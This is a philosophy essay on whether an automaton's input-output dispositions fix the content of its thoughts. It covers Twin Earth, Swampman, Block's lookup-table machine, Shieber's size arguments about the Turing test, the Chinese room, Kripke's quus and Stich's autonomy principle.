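A single pair of duplicates is enough to establish the result. Anyone who accepts Burge's verdict on arthritis must accept the result, even if they find Twin Earth unconvincing, and so must anyone who accepts only Davidson's verdict on Swampman. Both members of Burge's pair have thoughts, but the contents differ. In Davidson's example, he has thoughts and his replica, on his view, has none.

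Putnam's and Burge's examples refute slightly different claims. Macdonald points out that Putnam's twins live in one universe, and so in the same possible world. Burge compares a man with the way he might have been, which involves two possible worlds. An internalist could fall back on the weak claim that no two thinkers in the *same* world can match in their dispositions and differ in content. Putnam's example refutes this claim too, but Burge's does so only if we put his two communities in a single world, which is easy to do.

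None of this shows that a system with specification f lacks content. A rectangle's width alone does not determine its area either, but the rectangle still has an area when only its width is given.

The content of a thought might depend on the thinker's surroundings even if there were no internally identical twins with different thoughts. Martin Davies, as Macdonald reports, distinguishes the claim that content fails to supervene on what is inside the thinker from the claim that the most fundamental account of a thought has to mention the thinker's environment. The first claim implies the second, but not the reverse. If a creature's insides and surroundings necessarily varied together, it could have no twin in different surroundings, yet the fundamental account of its thoughts might still mention those surroundings. An internalist therefore cannot refute externalism just by finding a fault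 in every story about twins.

### Describing inputs and outputs widely

The result applies to short-arm descriptions, so an obvious reply is to use long-arm ones. One machine is disposed to print "water" on receiving water, and the other to print "water" on receiving XYZ. Described this way, the machines' dispositions differ, so content might supervene on dispositions after all.

Gilbert Harman is the best-known defender of the view that the roles that determine content extend into the world. In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman (1987) uses a single factor, a concept's role in perception, reasoning and action, which includes its relations to things in the world. Block also holds that content depends on a state's role in thinking, but in his version roles stop roughly at the skin, and he adds a second factor for reference.

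Millikan argues that long-arm dispositions cannot do this job without help from history. A little notation shows where the difficulty is. Let s(c) be the sequence of signals that an outside circumstance c would produce at a machine's sensors. Then the machine's long-arm specification is

F(c) = f(s(c)).

Two machines that share f and have the same sensors give the same output in every possible circumstance, so they also share F. Water and XYZ produce the same signals, so each machine would print "water" on receiving either liquid, and the difference between the machines disappears again. To restore it, one has to limit c to the circumstances that matter for each machine, namely water for the one on Earth and XYZ for the other.

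The relevant circumstances cannot be limited to those that actually occur. A thinker may have a thought about molybdenum and never come across the metal again. Swampman might see his wife's sister Elise in the garden, take her for his wife and never find out. If actual encounters fixed the content of his thought, his mistake would count as evidence about what he had in mind.

So the limit has to admit some circumstances that never occur and exclude others, and Millikan tries several ways of drawing it. One is to admit only things that actually exist, but she asks how far those things may change, since a good enough disguise would prevent anyone from recognising his wife. She also asks how far they may move. If they may be anywhere, what a man in Berkeley is thinking about depends on whether one of his friends has a double in Australia. Equipment raises similar questions, because glasses help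 people recognise things, while a field of mechanical rabbits would fool almost anyone.

Appealing to "normal conditions" does not settle the matter either, because the conditions that are normal for recognising something vary with a person's training. Millikan has learned to tell beeches from elms at some distance in decent light, but finds elms and ash trees harder to tell apart. Finding out which conditions count as normal for her requires looking at how she learned, so the appeal relies on history again.

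Millikan admits that putting the burden of proof on her opponents is not the best way to argue. She challenges them to find a principled limit that doesn't mention the past, and someone may yet do so. Harman can reply better than most, because the roles he describes already include relations to past and future things. But if he uses the past to select the relevant circumstances, he has added a history to the dispositions, as the other externalists do.

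Harman also distinguishes the use of symbols in calculation, such as adding up a column of figures, from their use in telling someone the total, and he thinks the first gives thoughts their content. The automaton's specification contains only what the machine tells people. A long-arm version of f would extend it outwards to lakes and birds, but would still leave out the reasoning that comes before the answer.

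### The internalist replies

An internalist can reject Putnam's verdict by arguing that "water" in 1750 may have applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and that chemists narrowed its meaning later. Putnam replies that speakers already used the word for whatever was the same liquid as their samples, whether or not they could identify it. His second example is harder to dismiss in this way. On Twin Earth the names of aluminium and molybdenum are swapped, and pans of the two metals look alike to everyone except experts. A metallurgist could tell the metals apart at once, so an internalist can't say that each word applied to the same things on both planets until science advanced.

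Internalists more often accept externalism about words but deny that it matters for psychology. Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, calls externalism the received view in semantics, which leaves room for disagreement about the mind. On Block's two-factor view, twins who say "Water is more greenish than bluish" share an inner factor, a form of narrow content, and differ only in what their words refer to.

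Jerry Fodor supported a position of this kind with an argument about causal powers. He says that comparing the powers of two things requires testing them across different contexts. If Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ swapped planets, each would presumably do whatever the other had done, so their states have the same powers and belong to the same psychological kind.

Burge objects that Fodor assumed his conclusion when he chose the contexts. He imagines an organ physically indistinguishable from a heart that evolved in some other creature to pump digestive waste. Biologists would classify the two organs as different kinds and judge each organ's powers by its own function. Macdonald concludes that stories about twins alone cannot settle the dispute, because each side brings assumptions about which contexts matter. Fodor later gave up his commitment to narrow content.

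Describing the automaton by the function f already classifies machines as Fodor proposed, because it means comparing them across every possible sequence of signals, regardless of which sequences belong to a machine's normal setting. So if two machines are alike under f, that is no evidence that Fodor's classification is the right one for thoughts.

### Content and the correction of errors

Buckner avoids some of the problems with looking to a system's past by considering what it is likely to learn next. He relies on systems that predict their own inputs. In his main example, a model of the hippocampus by Gluck and Myers, a network receives a stream of inputs, predicts the next one, compares the prediction with what arrives and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. It has too few internal units to memorise everything, so it must treat patterns alike when they predict the same outcomes.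 Over time, its representations tend to settle on stable regularities in the environment.

On this account, a representation's content is the property that it is likely to indicate better than it does now, in the same environment, if properly functioning error-correction learning changes it. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" He thinks she already had a representation of cats, not of cats-or-tigers, because she would probably learn to separate the two once she noticed her mistake.

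A frog has no content of this kind if it snaps at small metal pellets as readily as at flies and would never stop doing so. Buckner allows that evolution or basic conditioning may give it simpler contents.

Buckner supports the account with an experiment on ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner first trained ravens to use a peephole to find food they had watched an experimenter hide. Later the ravens hid food themselves beside an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The ravens behaved as they did when a visible rival was watching, and differently from when the window was covered, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner takes this to mean that they represent *seeing*, and not merely the direction of a rival's gaze, though some sceptics are still unconvinced.

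The function f is relevant to content of this sort because the histories it covers include long runs of correction. If the machine repeats a mistake whatever anyone types to it, it resembles the frog, and we can tell this from f. If its answers improve, we cannot tell from f whether a failed prediction altered a representation or the machine was built to give different answers after certain inputs. Two machines with the same f and the same learning mechanism might also be learning to track different birds because one is in Britain and the other is in Ohio. Buckner's account therefore also implies that content does not supervene on f.

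Buckner's account, like Dretske's and Millikan's, needs some history unless someone can explain both proper functioning and the simpler contents of the network's inputs without appealing to the past. Swampman is as ready to learn from his mistakes as Davidson was, so he seems more likely to have contentful states on Buckner's account than on the other two. But Buckner's definition requires the learning to be "properly functioning", and Millikan would reply that nothing in Swampman functions either properly or improperly. The network's inputs also carry simpler contents already, which Buckner traces to evolution, development and basic learning.

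For an automaton, the makers' design might supply the standard of proper functioning. The inputs are a greater problem if they consist only of typed text. The machine may predict "flycatcher", receive "thrush", and change its later answers accordingly. This improves its contact with robins only if the people typing reliably respond to robins themselves; otherwise, the machine is learning only what people type.

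## Whether dispositions to utter sentences are enough for thought

Burge's patient and Putnam's Oscar both have thoughts, and Burge and Putnam ask what those thoughts are about. An automaton that we know only by its specification f might have no thoughts. The argument that f leaves content open had to assume that at least one machine with this f thinks. That assumption would be safe if the right verbal dispositions were enough for thought, that is, if anything able to converse sensibly on any subject had thoughts of some kind.

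### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

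Because the messages are typed, a machine can take the test without looking or sounding human. The questions can be about almost anything, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. In the usual modern version, a judge talks to a machine and a person and has to say which is the machine. In both versions, the judge's only evidence about the machine is a sample of f.

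Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail his test because it thought in a way quite unlike a person's, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. The philosophical dispute is therefore about whether passing the test is enough for thought.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block doubts that human judges are a good measure of thought. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd, and very simple programs can fool them. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

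So Block leaves out the judge and grants the behaviourist, for the sake of argument, a satisfactory definition of a "sensible" reply. He then examines the claim that anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent, where "intelligent" means having thought or reason. He speaks of a capacity because people who are paralysed, or who prefer to play dumb, can think without being disposed to reply.

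The standard objections to behaviourism do not apply to this claim. An actor can fake pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could fake intelligence whatever question it was asked.

### The lookup-table machine

Block's counterexample is a machine that does this. Its programmers consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number is finite because there are only finitely many strings of letters of that length. The programmers record on tape the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

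When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

A second version stores a branching tree with one reply to each possible history of remarks, which removes the random choice. This tree is f written out for conversations of up to an hour. Each entry pairs a history w with the output f(w), and the machine only looks up the entry.

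Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and the conversation leading up to it. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

Block argues that the same complaint does not apply to every machine that people have programmed. He says engineers could give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it then showed would be its own, as a child's is even though the parents worked hard to produce it. The lookup-table machine would still only be finding entries on a tape if the tape had come about through a cosmic accident, so its trouble is not simply that somebody else did the thinking. Swampman is different because his insides match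 a thinker's.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The doctrine allows that creatures built differently from us can think. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be absurd to call them unintelligent after finding that their brains worked on different principles. Block excludes only the kind of processing a lookup-table machine uses and leaves the rest open. He says this machine lacks "richness" but admits that he cannot say what richness consists of. That gap matters because it leaves us no way to judge machines that are neither lookup tables nor much like people.

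*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processes. Talk about the present might reveal this lack, because the machine's replies were fixed before the conversation began and it can be right about today's news only by luck. Block answers that the programmers could make the machine imitate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years, since such a person can still think. He also argues that the senses could deliver their information in finitely many distinct signals, as a newspaper picture is made of dots. If so, programmers could in principle write a table of responses for a robot with cameras, and the robot would respond to its surroundings.

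### The size of the table

The table for even a short conversation is enormous. Suppose that the interrogator uses only the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary that Block mentions as a way to shrink the machine, and always types exactly ten words. Then the number of possible messages is

N = 850¹⁰ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁹.

A machine that must be ready for k messages in a row needs an entry for every sequence of up to k messages, which comes to N + N² + … + Nᵏ entries. The total is roughly Nᵏ because the last term is much larger than the others.

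| Messages from the interrogator | Words from the interrogator | Entries in the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2 | 20 | 3.9 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 3 | 30 | 7.6 × 10⁸⁷ |
| 5 | 50 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴⁶ |

Most of these messages are gibberish, although a judge could type gibberish. Block counts only sentences that make sense. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. With 100 sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs branches only for the interrogator's half of the conversation, but on the same assumptions there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ possible strings for that half.

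The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this point about size into a defence of the Turing test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) measures the variety of English by its entropy, about five bits per word, so guessing the next word from the preceding ones is on average about as hard as guessing among 2⁵, or 32, equally likely words. He generously assumes that the whole universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of possible conversations would reach that limit when the conversations were about 140 words long, which people can speak in less than a minute. More recent physics suggests a limit nearer 10¹²⁰ bits, which the table would reach at about 80 words.

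In calculations for a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses a formula for the longest test, in seconds, that a table could get through:

t = log₂(αr³) / β.

Here r is the radius of the machine, α is how densely it stores information, and β is the rate at which speech carries information, about 16.7 bits per second. A machine as big as the universe, storing one bit in the smallest physically meaningful volume, would last 36.6 seconds in the test. If its radius were ten times larger, it would last only 0.6 seconds longer, because t grows with the logarithm of the storage. Signals also take time to cross a large machine, and if one has to travel to the edge and back once during the test, the limit falls to 26.9 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

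### What a judge could learn from a conversation

These figures apply to a complete table, but a judge sees only one path through it. A small table, or a string of letters typed at random, might happen to contain the replies for that path. Shieber therefore uses the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which someone becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions and accepts a tiny chance of error.

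Suppose that a machine can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge picks k sequences at random, the probability that the machine nevertheless replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than

e^(−k/16).

For 100 tests this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 tests about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well can almost certainly handle at least half of all possibilities. If each test lasts longer than a minute, no table that fits in the universe could cover that many, so the machine must be producing its replies by a method that takes less space than a table.

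The calculation's weak point is its assumption that judges choose their questions at random. Real judges tend to ask similar things, such as where the other party lives or what they think of the weather, so a table of stock conversations would do better against them than the calculation implies. Shieber points out that judges can also choose questions based on earlier answers, which may expose a machine sooner. A judge who knows about the problem of predictable questions can avoid it, but a casual chat is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

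Block had anticipated the objection about size. He says behaviourists usually offered their view as an analysis of what it is to be intelligent, and a single possible counterexample refutes such an analysis whether or not anyone could build it. He adds that the machine might fit into a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that current physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely matter divides. But Block's argument does not require the machine to be physically possible, and Shieber concedes Block's point that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence.

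So the two largely answer different questions. If we only stipulate that an automaton has a certain f, it could still be a lookup table, so it does not follow that it thinks. But we can rule out a complete table when a real machine of ordinary size has talked sensibly for an hour to a determined judge. This applies to language models too.

Ruling out the table does not show that a machine thinks. Block suggests that a hybrid of a modest table and some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. He also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and moves a robot accordingly. It would need no table, but he thinks it arguably would not be thinking, only working out what a thinker's body would do. This second example is much less convincing than the first, because the computer contains a detailed counterpart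 of everything that happens in the person's brain and so hardly lacks richness. Block makes a similar claim about a robot whose computer works out its behaviour from a description of someone's psychological mechanisms, but Shieber reports that Block later said this claim went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from memorisation, and leaves open whether some other argument succeeds.

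### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that the right patterns of behaviour are all there is to having beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981) he describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. The observer assumes that a system is rational. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purposes. She then predicts that it will do what would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Most people play against a chess program this way. They expect it to take an undefended queen, even though they know nothing about its code.

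Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of cases. The pattern in the behaviour is real, and someone who predicted each movement from physics alone would miss it, so the beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. On this view, a thermostat is a believer of the most minimal kind and differs from a person only in degree. For Dennett, f alone does not settle content, since the observer also uses the system's situation to work out what it believes. But he would count a machine with a rich enough f, in some ordinary setting, as a thinker.

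The lookup-table machine is the obvious difficulty for the view that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. The stance works as well for the machine as for Aunt Bertha, at least for an hour. An observer who takes the machine to be an elderly woman with opinions about her nephew can predict its replies for as long as the tape lasts. On that view, the machine would have beliefs about the nephew.

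According to Block, Dennett made the objection about size when he responded to an early version of the paper, and favours an amended account. On this account, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. This excludes the table, but it also makes intelligence depend on something other than behaviour, which is the conclusion Block set out to prove. Block adds that if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine may qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not, because our brains may merely put it off.

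Dennett can fairly reply to the first point that nobody will ever meet a lookup table that can talk for an hour, so we can use sensible behaviour as our guide to belief without ever going wrong. That seems right as a policy for dealing with actual machines. But it shows only that behaviour is excellent evidence of thought, and Dennett wanted to make the stronger claim that belief consists in the pattern of behaviour.

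### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) takes the opposite extreme and rejects the idea that thermostats have beliefs. He holds that a car or an adding machine understands nothing. He thinks we say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because our tools serve our purposes, and we extend our own mental life to them as a figure of speech.

His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer "no", although the story did not say so. Some people claimed that such a program literally understood the stories.

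Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand out in response to which others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is a list of questions and the symbols he hands out are the answers. With practice he becomes so fast, and the rules become so good, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running the program does not give a computer understanding either.

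Block's lookup table shows that one crude way of producing the right f is not enough for thought. Searle's conclusion is much stronger, because he puts no limit on how sophisticated the rules are. If he is right, even specifying the machine's full functional organisation as well as f would not guarantee understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* therefore describes the argument as an attempt to refute functionalism. Block disagrees with Searle and thinks that some systems in which people shuffle symbols by rule would be intelligent.

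Critics mostly object that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules, paper and symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

This answer is too quick. Suppose someone asks the man in English what he would like for dinner, and he says a hamburger. Asked the same question in Chinese, he follows the memorised rules and produces the symbols for dumplings, without knowing that he has mentioned dumplings. The Chinese answers do not express his beliefs and wishes, so if they express anybody's, they express those of a second system that he is running. His failure to understand Chinese is little evidence about whether that system understands it. Searle would reply that our only reason to believe in a second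 mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that the critics have not shown that the system understands. But he needs to show that it doesn't, and the man's ignorance is not enough to show this.

Another reply puts the room inside a robot, so that some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's limbs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* records Searle's response that he would still only be following rules for symbols. He adds that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that thinking is just symbol manipulation, since the robot adds causal relations to the outside world. An externalist can accept that. On Putnam's view, the symbol for "hamburger" could not be about hamburgers without some such relation. Searle's man cannot tell whether the relation is there, because he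 receives only shapes, whether they come from a camera or on a slip of paper. The camera makes the symbol a better candidate for being about hamburgers, but it does not show that anything in the robot understands the symbol.

### Plus and quus

Even if a machine thinks, its dispositions may not settle what it means, even by words such as "plus" that have nothing to do with its surroundings. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke sets out an argument that they do not. He says the argument occurred to him on reading Wittgenstein, and he does not fully endorse it.

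Imagine someone who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which Kripke defines as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both plus and quus. Saying that she was following a rule for adding, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

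Kripke makes two objections to the natural answer that she was disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she is not disposed to give their sum. Infinitely many functions therefore agree with everything she is disposed to say. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, she cannot mean by "plus" whatever function matches her answers, because her mistakes would then count as correct.

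Both rest on the point that what someone means by "plus" determines which answer she ought to give, whereas her dispositions determine only which answer she will give.

The finiteness objection applies only to some automata. A machine with two internal states, one for carrying a 1 and one for not carrying, can add numbers of any length if it receives their digits in pairs, starting from the right. Its specification covers infinitely many sums, although a physical copy wears out after finitely many. Block's table is finite even as a specification, because it has no entries for sums that take more than an hour to type. It therefore fits addition no better than it fits a function that differs from addition only for those sums.

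Errors are a problem even for an infinite f. Turing's paper includes an example among its sample answers. When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105,621, though the correct sum is 105,721. Suppose that a machine is disposed to print 105,621 and otherwise does well.

| Question | Plus | Quus | What the machine prints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 + 30 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
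| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 34,957 + 70,764 | 105,721 | 5 | 105,621 |

The machine might be a faulty adding machine. It might be deliberately imitating a person, since Turing assumes that its best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. Or it might be correctly computing a third function, which gives 105,621 for this pair and the ordinary sum for every other pair. All three descriptions fit the same f. If the machine's meaning were whatever function its dispositions match, only the third description could be true, and no machine could ever miscalculate.

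We usually decide which function a manufactured machine is supposed to compute by asking what its makers intended. Two factories could build machines that both print 5 for 68 + 57, one intending an adding machine and the other a quus machine. The first factory's machine would then be faulty, while the second's would work correctly. So two machines can also share f and differ in content because of their makers' intentions, which, unlike Twin Earth cases, doesn't depend on the substances around them. But this relies on what the engineers meant by "plus", which Kripke's sceptic will question in the same way.

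### Ideal conditions

Dispositionalists usually reply that the relevant dispositions are those that would show under ideal conditions. A tired person makes slips, and a machine with a loose wire prints nonsense, but on this view what each means by "plus" is fixed by what it would answer if rested or repaired and given unlimited time and memory.

Kripke replies that nobody knows what would happen under such ideal conditions. A person whose brain had been enlarged to hold numbers of a trillion digits might go mad, or might start to compute quus. Defining ideal conditions as those in which her answers agree with what she means would guarantee the right result, but it would assume the fact that her dispositions were supposed to explain.

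Block encounters the same problem in replying to one of his imagined critics, who says that people, unlike the table, could keep up a conversation of any length if we ignored boredom, death and limits on memory. Block agrees that they probably could, but points out that describing this idealisation requires separating the mechanisms that process language from memory, motivation and emotion. This may be impossible if memory is integral to how language processing works. A behaviourist is not entitled to such distinctions, and neither is an observer who has only f, since f does not show which outputs are due to the machine and which to a loose wire.

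The dispositionalist can do better by denying that a disposition is just a fact about what would happen. In one of Schlosser's examples, a glass is still fragile even though a sorcerer stands ready to cover it with a protective coating the moment anything strikes it. Philosophers say the coating masks the disposition. Similarly, a machine might be disposed to print 105,721 while a faulty component masks that disposition, and the wrong answer would then not count against the claim that it means addition.

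This reply is an improvement because it explains how a system can have a disposition and fail to act on it. But we tell the coating from the glass by examining the glass. Similarly, we would have to open a machine to find out whether something is interfering with an adding circuit inside it, so the reply gives up on deriving meaning from f. Even opening the machine may not be enough. An engineer might find a circuit that adds correctly and a relay that lowers the hundreds digit in certain cases, and we would still face the original question of whether the relay is a fault or part of the design. Millikan would answer it by looking at the machine's history, and she would say the same about brains.

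Another reply does not require opening the machine. David Lewis suggested that some interpretations are better than others because they use more natural properties and functions, and that addition is more natural than quus. An interpreter could then choose the function that best combines simplicity with fit to the machine's answers, and treat the remaining answers as errors. For the table above, this gives the verdict most people would give, that the machine adds and has made one mistake. This seems the most promising way to get a standard of correctness from dispositions. However, a machine carefully built to compute quus, but rarely given a number above 56, might count as a faulty adding machine. The reply also does not distinguish what Oscar means by "water" from what his twin means, since H₂O and XYZ are equally natural kinds of liquid.

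Kripke proposes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about an individual alone makes it true that she means plus, but that other people are justified in saying she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough. They stop saying it if she starts answering 5. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because it seems to make meaning depend on what a community is prepared to say. On this view, the automaton's f would matter only in relation to a community whose answers are available for comparison. A machine could count as adding if people used it for their accounts and repaired it when it disagreed with them, but not if it had the same f and no one to check it.

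## Whether externalist content can predict behaviour

If a community uses an automaton for its accounts, the machine's word "plus" may mean something that its input-output function f does not determine. An accountant who only wants to predict the machine's next digits may not care what "plus" means. Philosophers raise a similar doubt about people. If the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker, it is not obvious how knowing that content would help predict what the thinker will do.

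### Three claims that conflict

The doubt arises from three claims, each plausible by itself.

1. Psychological concepts such as belief and desire serve to predict in detail what people do.
2. What makes two predictive states the same or different is how they relate to inputs and outputs.
3. What makes two thoughts the same or different is their wide content.

Putnam's twins, Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, respond to the same signals with the same movements, so they are in the same predictive states. But Oscar₁ thinks about H₂O and Oscar₂ about XYZ, so their thoughts differ in wide content. Thoughts therefore seem not to be predictive states, which conflicts with the supposed purpose of our concepts of belief and desire, namely prediction. This conflict depends on our describing inputs and outputs in the short-arm way, as signals and movements.

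Heal gives up the claim that psychological concepts serve detailed prediction. Stephen Stich keeps the other two claims and concludes that a science of behaviour may have little use for beliefs and desires as we ordinarily understand them. Fodor wants to save beliefs and desires for science, so he limits the role of wide content. As Macdonald explains, Fodor accepts externalism about what people's thoughts are, but denies that a scientific psychology should classify thoughts by their wide content.

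Burge and Christopher Peacocke reply that the behaviour that psychologists explain may involve things outside the body. Williamson argues that states that depend on the environment sometimes predict better than purely internal ones. Dona Warren thinks the conflict arises only if we explain behaviour by applying a theory.

### The autonomy principle

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), Stich imagines a technology that copies people atom for atom. His principle of psychological autonomy holds that a person and such a replica share every property that a theory may use to explain behaviour. These properties must supervene on the organism's current, internal physical properties. Its past and surroundings matter only through their effects inside it.

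The principle allows that a person and a replica may differ in other psychological respects. Someone who watched the Watergate hearings on television remembers seeing them, while a replica made years later only seems to remember. Stich calls remembering a "hybrid" because it combines something purely psychological with a fact about the past. Knowledge is another hybrid. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. If the person who told him this had only been guessing, Jones would not have known it, but he would still have believed it and written the same answer. Stich concludes that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant".

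Stich then argues that a great many ordinary beliefs have the same defect. He assumes that if your belief is true and mine is false, we do not have the same belief. Stich correctly believes that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. His newly made replica falsely believes that he himself has tasted one, and both would answer "yes" if asked whether they had. Similarly, a man frozen in the twentieth century and thawed in Iceland a century or two later would still believe that it was the twentieth century and that there were strawberry farms nearby. His beliefs would have changed from true to false while his body stayed the same.

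In another case, one of Stich's ancestors hears in 1700, from a source he trusts, that lizards dissolve in water. His twin on Twin Earth hears the same story about XYZ, and some lizards there do dissolve in XYZ. The ancestor's belief is false and his twin's is true, so they have different beliefs, although they are physically identical. The autonomy principle therefore excludes both beliefs from any theory that explains behaviour.

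Stich's critics pointed out that we sometimes count two beliefs as the same even though only one is true. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is natural to say they share a belief. Stich replied by limiting his argument to views on which belief is a relation between a person and an abstract object, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. This concession matters most for the wine and thawed-man cases, which involve beliefs about "me", "now" and "here". The lizard case seems stronger, since nothing in the ancestor's belief works like the word "I".

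The principle also needs support. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich recalls that he said little in its defence because he thought it was obvious and widely shared. He later became more cautious about what follows from it. In a reply to the philosopher Frances Egan, he quotes his own later view that "the jury is still out" on whether a successful science can use categories such as belief.

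Because the principle compares physical replicas, it does not imply that two automata with the same f have the same psychology. The two-state and four-state counters differ internally, and a psychologist who accepts the principle could treat that difference as important. The principle excludes any difference that lies only in the lakes, birds or engineers around the machines.

### The argument from causal powers

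Fodor's argument about causal powers tries to supply the missing support. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, reconstruct the reasoning in steps:

1. Psychologists explain what people do by bringing them under causal generalisations, which hold if other things are equal.
2. These generalisations apply to people because of their causal powers, that is, because of what they are able to bring about.
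3. Causal powers depend on what is inside a thing. Colin McGinn compares brains with billiard balls, whose effects depend on how the balls are where they collide, and not on how things are elsewhere.
4. So the properties that psychologists use to explain behaviour must supervene on what is in the head.

Knowledge fails this test because nobody can know something false, and whether a belief about the world is true usually depends on facts outside the believer's head. If externalism is correct, the belief that water quenches thirst also fails it.

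Fodor has an example meant to show how odd it would be to ignore causal powers. He calls every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain dime is heads up, and a T-particle while it is tails up. Turning the dime over changes every particle from one kind to the other. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* reports that he says a particle physics using these kinds would be "mad", since whether something is an H-particle has no bearing on what it can cause.

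This shows that some, but not all, relations are useless for explanation. Astronomers classify a lump of rock as a moon because it orbits a planet, and they can predict its path from that relation. Fodor can accept this, because the planet pulls on the moon, whereas his coin does nothing to distant particles. So we need to know whether wide content is more like an orbit or the position of the coin.

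Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, thinks that Fodor conflates the claim that the causal powers of mental states supervene on local neural structure with the claim that the particular relations in Putnam's and Burge's examples make no difference to causal powers. Crawford accepts only the second claim, and he agrees with Fodor that twins belong to the same psychological kind. Crawford's position seems better because it does not rule out relations in general, which would be hard to reconcile with astronomy, but still counts against using the difference between H₂O and XYZ to explain what Oscar does.

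### Predicting a thirsty man

Causal powers are hard to define, and we can state much of the dispute without them by using probabilities. Let I be a full description of a person's internal state, S the signals that reach the person up to the moment of acting, W the wide content of the person's thoughts, and M a movement. Then

P(M | I, S, W) = P(M | I, S).

Once an observer knows I and S, learning W does not change the probability of any movement. The equation holds because anything that affects Oscar's arm must act through the signals that reach him or through what is already inside him.

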